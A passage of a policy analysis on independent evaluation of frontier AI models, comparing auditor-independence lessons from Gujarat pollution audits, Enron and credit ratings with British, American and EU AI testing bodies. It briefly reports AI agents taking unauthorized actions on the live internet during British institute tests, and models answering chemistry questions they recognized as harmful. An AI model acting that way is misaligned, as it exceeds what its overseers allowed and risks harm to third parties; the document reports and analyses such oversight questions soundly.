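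In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose that Congress create a federal clearinghouse to take the choice of auditor away from developers. The clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards. It would collect fees from the industry so that new firms could enter the market without depending on a single client. It would also assign an auditor to each audit, so that a firm could write a severe report without worrying about whether the developer would hire it again. Researchers have tested this kind of assignment on auditors in another industry.

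Garcia and Siegel Singh leave the testing to private firms partly because of two Supreme Court decisions. *Loper Bright* ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss members of independent agencies. They expect federal agencies to lose much of their independence and expertise as a result. This is a fair reason not to rely on a government tester alone, but a federal clearinghouse would face similar pressure. For instance, an administration that disliked METR's ties to effective altruism could try to deny it accreditation.

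The fees in this proposal are also opt-in. A developer that expects a hard examination could stay out, so the clearinghouse would mainly examine the companies with the least to hide. The proposal would work better with a duty like Illinois's, so that large developers had to undergo an audit and could not choose the auditor.

Firms that are assigned clients automatically have less reason to improve. Hadfield and Clark wanted private regulators to compete because competition encourages better methods. The clearinghouse could give more work to firms that find serious problems, but firms might then exaggerate minor ones, so someone would have to judge the quality of their findings.

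Developers would also find it harder to shop for a lenient auditor if other experts could read the audits, because an auditor known to approve everything would do less to reassure the public. Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that the law should require evaluators to publish a review of a developer's risk report, including whether the redactions were appropriate and whether the evaluator disagreed with the main claims. The proposal, which the Assembly committee quotes, would protect the confidentiality of matters such as trade secrets and national security, but not of criticism of the company. Neither California nor Illinois requires this much disclosure.

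CDT's guidance, which sets out eight conditions for effective outside assessment, covers more than the choice of auditor. A full assessment may need experts in fields from cybersecurity and privacy to mental health, Jefferson Public Radio reports, and should also examine the incentives inside the company. By this standard, a developer could get an easy audit even from a strict firm by keeping the scope narrow. CDT cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. The Illinois audit could also be too narrow.

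Matt O'Shaughnessy, who co-wrote CDT's guidance, warns that organizations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan worries more about companies that use voluntary tests to reassure the public without seriously looking for problems, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Both effects are plausible. A required audit at least reaches companies that would not have volunteered, and a willing company can still invite an evaluator such as METR to do more.

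### The six answers

| Question | California's two laws | California's expert group | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | The company, from registered auditors if the audit is covered | Possibly the state | The developer |
| Who pays? | Usually the company, at market rates for an IVO | Companies, with a surcharge for CalCompute | The developer |
| What may it see? | Whatever the company agrees to show | Models during training, development and deployment; details not settled | All materials reasonably necessary |
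| Who decides what is published? | The company, which receives the report | Not settled | The developer publishes a summary; two state bodies can read the report |
| Who can stop a model? | The company | The state, in an emergency | The developer |
| Who holds the evaluator to account? | The Government Operations Agency, or the accountancy board for accountants | The state, through licences | No licensing body; the attorney general can read its reports |

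In Illinois, a bad audit can lead to a fine but does not block a model's release. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even the higher penalty is at most 0.6% of the annual revenue of the smallest company the law covers. A developer in close competition with others might decide that a release is worth the fine. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would license verification organizations nationally and require large developers to use them twice a year.

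## What other industries show about who pays the auditor

In most of the private arrangements described so far, the developer chooses its evaluator, and in several it also pays. Critics of this often cite Enron's auditor or the agencies that rated mortgage bonds before 2008. The best evidence comes from western India, where economists could compare auditors' reports on factories with the factories' actual emissions.

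### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered industrial plants with a high potential for pollution to have an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors were supposed to visit in three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and send their report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules required audit teams to requalify every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the Board to strike off a firm for inaccurate reports.

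*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that this system was largely corrupt. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480 at the time) for an audit, but proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particulate matter, an air pollutant, most of them only just. Independent engineers measured the same pollutant at these plants and found that 59% of the readings were over the limit.

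In 2009 and 2010 the researchers and the Board tried another system. Their sample was all 473 plants subject to this kind of audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. About half, chosen at random, came under new rules, while the rest continued to hire their own auditors. The new rules made four changes:

1. Random assignment. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
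2. Payment from a central pool. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. Back-checks. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
4. Incentive pay, in the second year only. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

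Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement came from the auditors' incentives rather than from better auditors.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives as 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. A few plants under the old rules had extremely high readings, which the researchers think were genuine. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimated effect.

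The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the Board punished violations. When readings were more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in over 70% of cases. It did so in under 10% of cases when readings were less than one and a half times the limit, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit.

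The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed, though there are some clues. Reported pollution jumped when incentive pay began. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old rules after a recent back-check at one of them, apparently because they realized that someone might check there too. The researchers caution that the results might weaken over more than two years, for instance if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

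Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software that gives auditors and officials no say in the assignments. 3ie, an organization that helped fund the study, attributes the adoption partly to unusual local conditions. Courts had long supervised pollution control in the state, the Board had taken part in the research from the start, and even the plants and auditors agreed that the old system didn't work. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since made random assignment part of India's national rules for environmental audits. It left the fees to later guidelines, so the national system could assign auditors randomly without pooling the payments to them.

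### Why one reform may not be enough

Duflo and colleagues argue that assignment, pooled payment and back-checks need each other. A small example shows why. All its numbers are invented.

Suppose an auditor finds a serious problem at a client and can either disclose it or write a clean report. The client is worth $600,000 in future profits and has a 50% chance of leaving after a bad report, which is an expected loss of $300,000. The client would also withhold $100,000 of this year's fee, so disclosing the problem would cost the auditor an expected $400,000.

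An auditor that files a false report also takes a risk. If caught, it would lose its licence and its other clients, at a cost of $2 million. Without back-checks, the chance of being caught is 2%, so the expected cost is $40,000. Back-checks raise the chance to 10% and the expected cost to $200,000.

| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Cost of an honest report | Cost of a false report | Cheaper choice |
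|---|---|---|---|
| Client chooses and pays | $400,000 | $40,000 | False, by $360,000 |
| Back-checks only | $400,000 | $200,000 | False, by $200,000 |
| Pooled payment only | $300,000 | $40,000 | False, by $260,000 |
| Assignment only | $100,000 | $40,000 | False, by $60,000 |
| Assignment and pooled payment | $0 | $40,000 | Honest, by $40,000 |
| All three | $0 | $200,000 | Honest, by $200,000 |

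Assigning auditors to clients removes the auditor's fear of losing the client, and paying auditors from a common pool removes the client's control over the fee. Together, these changes leave the auditor financially better off reporting honestly, but a bribe of a little over $40,000 would reverse that. If back-checks are added, the bribe would have to exceed $200,000.

With other numbers, one reform might be enough. For instance, if back-checks caught a quarter of false reports, the expected cost of lying would be $500,000, and the auditor would do better to be honest even if the client could dismiss it. The example also assumes that auditors coolly weigh costs and benefits. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests can't remain impartial even if they want to.

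### Arthur Andersen and the board that inspects auditors

Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world when its client Enron, a Texas energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron had used a network of partnerships to hide debts and inflate its profits, and Andersen had approved the accounts. In 2000 Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit services. Early in 2001, Andersen partners discussed whether to keep such a risky client, and decided to do so after noting that its fees could reach $100 million a year.

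Andersen could easily have done without Enron, which provided less than 1% of its worldwide revenue. But the partner in charge of the audit and his colleagues in Houston depended on Enron, which was by far their most important client. This weakens the argument that Accenture, which began as Andersen's consulting arm, is too large for Anthropic's money to influence. The size of the firm matters less than how much the people who write the report depend on the client.

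The prospect of ruin did not make Andersen's auditors careful enough. The firm's staff destroyed Enron documents as investigators closed in, and a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients and almost all its employees.

Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and required a committee of independent directors to choose the auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can punish them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, appoints the board's members. Three former SEC chairmen wanted companies to change auditors at regular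 intervals, but Congress did not require this.

The company under audit therefore still chooses and pays its auditor, through its directors. Of the measures in the Gujarat experiment, Congress added back-checks but not random assignment or pooled payment. Unlike the back-checks in Gujarat, PCAOB inspections examine whether the auditor gathered enough evidence for its opinion in selected audits, and inspectors don't redo the accounts. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and most others at least once every three years.

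Some evidence suggests that inspections work. Several foreign governments long refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors on their territory, so researchers could compare auditors who were subject to inspection with those who were not. The accounting scholar Phillip Lamoreaux found in 2016 that auditors subject to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls.

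Inspectors still find many poor audits. According to Accounting Today's *PCAOB sees improvements in largest audit firms*, 46% of inspected audits had serious deficiencies in 2023 and 39% did in 2024, across all the firms inspected. A deficiency means the auditor lacked sufficient evidence, but the accounts may still be correct, as the PCAOB (2026) points out in its report on Deloitte.

For the four largest firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), the rate fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the Center for Audit Quality, which speaks for the auditing profession, calls the latest results a sign of meaningful progress. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, questions them. It calculates that the 2025 drop had a 1 in 14,000 probability of arising by chance, and that the earlier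 trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%.

The author suspects that the PCAOB became more lenient. Under the second Trump administration, the SEC replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. Audit firms see their inspection reports in draft and can ask the board to change them. In July 2026 the law firm King & Spalding wrote that there had "never been a better time" to challenge findings successfully. The four reports are also dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. This could mean that some firms contested theirs.

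None of this proves that the board softened its findings, as the author acknowledges. The auditors may have improved, or the inspectors may have selected easier audits. Outsiders can't find out, because the law keeps the drafts and the objections secret. It also keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm deals with them within 12 months. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) reports deficiency rates of 33% and 34% in the same year for Grant Thornton and BDO, the next two largest firms, so any new leniency did not help every firm equally.

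The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues want for AI would face the same danger. A government that can replace its members and cut its budget can weaken every audit the body oversees without changing any rules for auditors. Publishing draft findings alongside final ones would at least make the weakening visible.

### Credit ratings and a reform that ended in a study

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. In the 2000s, banks that sold securities backed by home loans paid rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's to rate those securities. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the one with the most favourable answer. The agencies gave their highest rating, triple-A, to thousands of securities that depended on risky loans.

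Many investors relied on these ratings, and some could buy only highly rated securities. When house prices fell and borrowers stopped paying, the securities lost much of their value, and banks around the world suffered heavy losses. The commission that investigated the crisis for Congress reported that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

Flawed models contributed too, since the agencies underestimated how far house prices could fall everywhere at once, so wrong ratings alone don't prove that fees corrupted anyone. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that come closer to proving it. In one, agency staff who monitored existing ratings judged complex securities more accurately than colleagues who handled new business. The other compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers paid and one that investors paid. The ratings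 differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

In 2010 the Senate voted for a remedy much like the one in Gujarat. Under an amendment by Senator Al Franken, a board overseen by the SEC would have assigned a rating agency to each new structured security, such as a mortgage bond. The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, instead required the SEC to study the idea first. JD Supra, a legal news service, reports that the SEC had 24 months to finish the study, which put the deadline in July 2012.

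The SEC published its *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* in December 2012, and the commissioners took no position on its findings. According to the law firm Orrick, the staff considered assigning rating agencies, changing an existing rule, and finding other ways to pay for ratings. The existing rule was meant to give agencies that an issuer had not hired the same information as the agency it had hired, so that they could publish competing ratings. The staff recommended only a roundtable discussion as the next step. The SEC held one in May 2013 and did not set up an assignment system.

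Opponents reasonably objected that assignment would weaken competition between agencies, and that investors might treat a rating from an officially assigned agency as having the government's approval. Delay probably mattered as much as these objections. By 2013 the crisis was five years old, and the large agencies had a profitable business to defend. In Gujarat, by contrast, the auditors earned little from a system that everyone considered broken, and a regulator was ready to try something else.

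Proposals to assign AI evaluators, such as the one for a federal clearinghouse, could end the same way. California's expert group has only suggested that the state consider assigning evaluators. If the state commissions a study without a deadline for acting on it, people may forget the Hugging Face attack before the state does anything.

### What carries over to AI

The clearest lesson for AI is that an evaluator's good reputation doesn't make up for bad terms of appointment and pay. The same audit firms in Gujarat behaved differently depending on who assigned and paid them. An evaluator that is scrupulous today could slowly become more lenient if a developer can replace it.

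However, evaluators differ in what they could lose by reporting honestly. METR takes no fees but could lose its access, so pooled payment would do little for it. Assignment would help protect that access if the developer were also required to admit the assigned evaluator. A commercial firm also needs its fees protected. Neither reform would stop a developer from offering an evaluator's staff well-paid jobs, a form of side payment that hardly mattered in Gujarat.

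Back-checks are harder to copy in AI. The engineers in Gujarat could return to the same chimney within days, use the same methods and compare the result with a legal limit. Two competent AI evaluators may get different results from the same model, and there are few accepted measures to settle who is right. An auditor could therefore explain away a false report as an honest difference in method. In the invented example, the chance of exposure would stay close to 2%, and a job offer worth more than $40,000 could outweigh that risk.

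The PCAOB's method may suit AI better for now. An inspector can check an evaluator's records to see whether it ran the tests it described, followed up on suspicious results and had enough evidence for its conclusion. The inspector can do this without agreement on how dangerous a model is, but needs a standard for how much evidence is enough, which AI evaluators are only beginning to develop.

The rule on sharing information with rival rating agencies suggests another check. A developer could give a second evaluator the same material as the first, and both could publish their conclusions. If they disagreed, readers would at least learn that the evidence was unclear. But the developer would have to share its secrets more widely.

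The shortage of evaluators also limits the use of random assignment. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all certified for the same task. Only a handful of organizations can examine a frontier model in depth, and they have different skills, so a random draw might send a biosecurity group to study sabotage. A public body could instead match evaluators to risks, as long as the developer had no say in the choice. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an evaluator would with a frontier developer.

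Rules that limit moves between auditors and developers would make the shortage of specialists worse. Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period before such moves, but accept that a long one might exclude too many specialists. They suggest that recent employees of AI companies could do narrow technical jobs within an audit instead of leading it.

Having so few developers does make back-checks easier. If each of the six companies that signed the White House accord had one audit a year, back-checking 20% of the audits would mean about one back-check a year. A regulator could afford to back-check all six if it could find enough qualified people who did not compete for the audits.

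Even accurate reports may not change what developers do. In Gujarat, plants that expected only a warning letter mostly did not cut their pollution. The dirtiest plants did, because the state pollution board could close them or cut off their electricity. METR and OpenAI's evaluators report to companies that no outsider can punish in this way for releasing a dangerous model.

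## Government testers without legal powers: the British and American institutes

Britain and the United States each have a government office that tests frontier models before release. Taxpayers fund both, so neither depends on a developer's fees. But neither can make a developer hand over a model or withhold one from release. Their influence depends on whether developers and the two governments choose to act on their findings.

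### Two institutes and their changing names

Both institutes date from November 2023, when Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety. The British government turned a taskforce it had set up that year into the AI Safety Institute, within its science and technology department. The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes its mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe frontier models are. On 14 February 2025 it became the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

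President Biden's administration placed the US AI Safety Institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 its name was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

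The two institutes differ most in size. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the American centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counts about $15 million for 2026 because it includes half of a $10 million federal loan. It says the British institute has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80–90 million.

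In six months, METR's donors promised it about seven times the American centre's annual allocation. By Brundage and colleagues' cost estimates, the centre could not afford audits strong enough to catch most concealment at all six companies that signed the White House accord. It does have skilled staff, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who previously led alignment work at OpenAI.

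### The American centre's unsettled role

In May 2026 the centre seemed to be gaining influence. It signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* described it as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing. It had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models. In March it had also taken on the job of helping federal agencies test AI tools before using them, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*.

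But in April the White House removed the centre's director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent institute, has been acting director since August.

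In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. In August members of Congress began asking why, but the centre was still not publishing in November.

President Trump also gave the most important decision about testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), which specializes in electronic intelligence. On 2 June he signed an executive order setting up a voluntary review of models with advanced hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, as National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) explains. The Treasury and the defence and homeland security departments designed the review and needed only to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST.

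In October the administration decided to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, they will answer to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The centre still has a part in the new reviews, but outsiders cannot easily tell how large it is.

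### How a voluntary test runs

The American agreements and the June order set out most of the process. British tests are broadly similar but don't involve the NSA's decision or the 30-day limit.

1. Agreement. The developer and the institute agree on terms for testing, which can cover a model both before and after its release. A developer may decline.
2. Selection. The developer offers a model. In the American review, the NSA's director then decides whether its hacking abilities exceed a threshold based on classified tests.
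3. Access. If the model exceeds the threshold, the government can have it for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. Developers frequently supply a version with weakened or no safeguards, because a model that refuses a question may still know the answer.
4. Testing. The institute's staff run the tests. Experts from other American agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings.
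5. Feedback. The institute tells the developer what it found. The developer decides whether to change the model, delay it or release it as planned.
6. Publication. The institute may publish its findings, and the developer may describe them in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model.

Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer much less. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, and Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the change as a compromise between officials concerned about national security and opponents of regulation. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony in May after prominent technology figures objected overnight. They included Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies build models that the government would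 test. Developers can evidently influence a government test before it begins, even if they don't pay the tester.

The detailed rules are secret. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported in early August that officials had finished them, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found them still unpublished in September. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* points out that a developer the White House had not briefed might have to decide whether to join without seeing the terms.

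Developers also differ in how much access they give. In one early test, Google DeepMind gave the British institute only a model with its safety training and filters in place, and did not let the institute fine-tune it. Such a test shows how the model behaves for ordinary users, but not what a thief could do with a stolen copy. Some developers hesitate to give deeper access because they fear leaks, though technical methods might eventually reassure them. The American centre is working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

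### What a state can add

To judge whether a model would help someone build a chemical weapon, a tester has to know which steps that person would otherwise fail at. Governments keep much of this knowledge secret. Officials with security clearances can check a model's answers against it, whereas a private evaluator may not recognize a dangerous answer or may have to rely on published research. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that outside testers lack both the clearances and the capacity to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. He is right about clearances, but METR's finances suggest that a private group can sometimes raise more money than the American centre receives.

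A government can also commission tests that no developer has seen. In October 2026 Scale AI announced DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with the American centre. Government officials chose the subject. Experts wrote and reviewed the questions, which concern procedures with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale keeps the questions private because models can learn to do well on a widely available test without getting better at the underlying task.

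Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on the questions. They answered about half correctly, and the best reached about 67%. The models often recognized that a question could have a harmful use but answered it anyway, which most surprised Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag. They were also no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low, though the researchers would have expected them to be. This suggests a weakness in the safeguards that developers could fix. The accuracy figures are weaker evidence of danger, since a correct answer on a test doesn't show that a beginner could carry out the procedure in a laboratory.

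The project also shows how a small agency comes to depend on contractors. Scale builds testing tools for private companies as well as governments, and Meta bought nearly half of Scale in 2025. Max Fenkell, who runs Scale's government relations, told FedScoop that the company could easily build such tests "over and over again" in other fields. The government would need enough experts of its own to notice if a contractor's test was too easy.

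Public funding frees the institutes from the need to please a client. Google DeepMind, by contrast, pays its external evaluators for their time, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The Gujarat experiment suggests that who pays the auditor matters, but the auditors there also had guaranteed access to the plants. The institutes have no such guarantee, so a developer they annoy can't cut their budget but may refuse them access to its next model.

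### Who oversees a public tester

In August 2026 the British institute disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during its tests. Public testers can therefore make the same kind of mistake as developers and their contractors, whose tests reached real companies' systems earlier that year.

In Britain the responsible minister answers to Parliament, whose committees can question officials in public, so the institute is more accountable than METR. But few members of Parliament could tell whether the institute had isolated its agents properly. A developer could, and might withhold its next model until the institute improved its precautions. The developer might also use the incident as an excuse to avoid a strict evaluator.

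Technical specialists from outside both the institute and the AI companies would make better inspectors. They could review the institute's records, much as the PCAOB reviews an accounting firm's, to check how staff isolated the agents and how quickly they noticed the problem. Without such a review, the public learns about a failure only if the institute admits it, as the British institute did.

### Whether advice changes a release

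Developers have fixed some problems that the institutes found before a release. Transformer reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found. Neither card lists any from the American centre. The centre may have found some that it could not make public, so their absence is weak evidence about the quality of its work.

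The treatment of Mythos and Fable is stronger evidence of the centre's lack of influence in Washington. In June the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export controls on the two models. The centre is part of that department and apparently tested one of the models a few days before it went offline, but its findings seem to have had little effect. Transformer describes a struggle among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The American government can evidently restrict a model when it wants to, but it had no procedure that tied this decision to the evidence from its own testers.

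The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, provides the most systematic evidence on how companies respond. It covers evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations between March 2023 and August 2026. For each adverse finding, the researchers looked for public evidence that a company or a policymaker had responded.

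| What Casper and colleagues counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Findings that also met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings without a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 (86%) |

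They used the developers' own published safety frameworks to decide what might be a hazard, so a company could not easily dismiss the findings as concerns it did not share. They counted a response only if the company had publicly described a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. Only 25 of the 179 significant-risk findings met this test. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but this led to binding action in only one case.

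The 86% may include warnings that companies acted on. A company may fix a weakness quietly to avoid helping attackers or admitting that the weakness existed. It may also fix a problem before the evaluator publishes anything, which is the purpose of testing before release. The study relies on public documents, so it would miss much of the American centre's work. It also combines government institutes with academics and other evaluators, so the overall figure can't show which of them companies take most seriously.

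The count may also make companies look better than they should, since a company can announce a safeguard that doesn't work. A second test would reveal this, but few arrangements provide for one. The paper concludes only that public evidence of companies responding consistently is limited, and it recommends formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up like those in other industries.

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations. When it addresses one to the Department of Transportation, however, the Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days. Under a similar duty, AI companies would still decide whether to release a model, but they would have to respond to the testers' recommendations. Future studies like Casper's would also have better evidence, because companies would have to say whether they had acted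 and why.

### Cooperation and its price

The main argument for voluntary testing is that developers share more with a partner than with an enforcer. A company facing a legal demand might send only what the law lists and have its lawyers answer every question. Developers have given the American centre access to unreleased models with their safeguards removed, and the centre's agreements allow the work to change as the technology does. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

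The British institute's record partly supports this defence. It has no more legal power than the American centre but has achieved more, probably because it has more money, more staff and steadier political support. But companies cooperate most readily when a finding leads to a small repair. It is much less certain that a company would volunteer evidence that could block a major launch, and nobody can count the tests that developers declined.

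*Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* objects to the whole approach because a developer can proceed unless someone else proves that its model is dangerous. The essay quotes the British institute's own statement that its evaluations are "not comprehensive assessments of an AI system's safety". A developer can still benefit from mentioning such a test, since customers may take it for official approval. However, the institutes cannot change who has to prove what, because the law decides that. A country that required developers to prove their models safe, as makers of new medicines must, would still need people who knew how to test models.

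Governments can also change what a tester looks for. Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names within five months of each other. In the United States, a draft clause for federal AI contracts would allow evaluations for "unsolicited ideological content", though FedScoop found it unclear whether the American centre's work for other agencies would include such evaluations. An administration could keep a tester working but direct it away from dangers that would embarrass companies the administration favours.

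Critics of the centre's move toward the White House fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry. Others think the move could bring it more prominence and money. Both could happen, since the centre clearly needed better access to decision-makers after the Mythos episode, but those decision-makers also want American companies to lead the world.

Britain's experience suggests that closeness to power matters less than whether an institute publishes its results. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became its interim director. But the institute still publishes reports, so outsiders have some chance of noticing when a minister's claims contradict its results. The American centre could regain some independence by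 publishing again, with the classified parts removed.

The institutes need people who have built frontier models, and most of those people have worked for a developer. Christiano came from OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, so a government tester may not bring a fresh outlook. Employees may also hope to return to better-paid jobs at the companies they test. The institutes could require staff to declare past and prospective employers, and keep them off tests of those companies. This would deter fewer applicants than a long ban on taking such jobs, but a centre with a $10 million budget has few other experts to run those tests.

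### The six answers

| Question | British institute | American centre, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | The government created it; each developer decides whether to take part | The same |
| Who pays? | Taxpayers | Taxpayers |
| What may it see? | What the developer agrees to share, including unreleased models | The same, often with safeguards removed; up to 30 days before trusted partners in the new review |
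| Who decides what is published? | The institute for its own reports; developers for their system cards | The administration, which stopped the centre's reports in June |
| Who can stop a model? | The developer | The developer; the government has used export controls |
| Who holds the evaluator to account? | Ministers and Parliament | The Commerce Department, increasingly the White House, and Congress |

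A bill before Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the American centre's tasks into law and raise its funding to $20 million. It would also require a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST and give it more authority. The bill would make it harder for a later administration to abolish the centre, but developers could still ignore its advice.

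## Agencies that can demand access or block a model: the European AI Office and American bills

The British and American institutes test only what developers agree to show them. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand information about a model, test it without the developer's agreement, fine the developer and keep the model off the European market. By early December it had only asked questions. Bills before the US Congress would give American officials some of these powers, but Congress has passed none of them. The regulators of aircraft and banks have had comparable powers for decades, so their record is better evidence of how such an agency might behave.

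### What European law allows

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which normally include any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists the main duties for these models: testing them (including with deliberate attacks), reducing the risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the models from cyberattack. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules and can take four steps to do so.

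1. Information. Under Article 91 the Commission can require a developer to hand over documents and explain how it complies. An incorrect or misleading answer can lead to a fine.
2. Evaluation. Under European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may test a model if the developer's answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult a board of the member states. An alert from the Act's scientific panel, which has 60 members, can also prompt a test.
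3. Changes. The Commission can ask the developer to reduce a risk. In extreme cases it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports.
4. Fines. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* gives the maximum as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore have to pay €600 million.

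The access rules are broader than any contract between a developer and an evaluator described so far. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows officials to ask for source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure, up to everything the developer's employees can access. Even METR's access at Anthropic excludes the models' architecture. The Commission can also make a developer stop logging what officials do with the model, since the logs could reveal the test questions.

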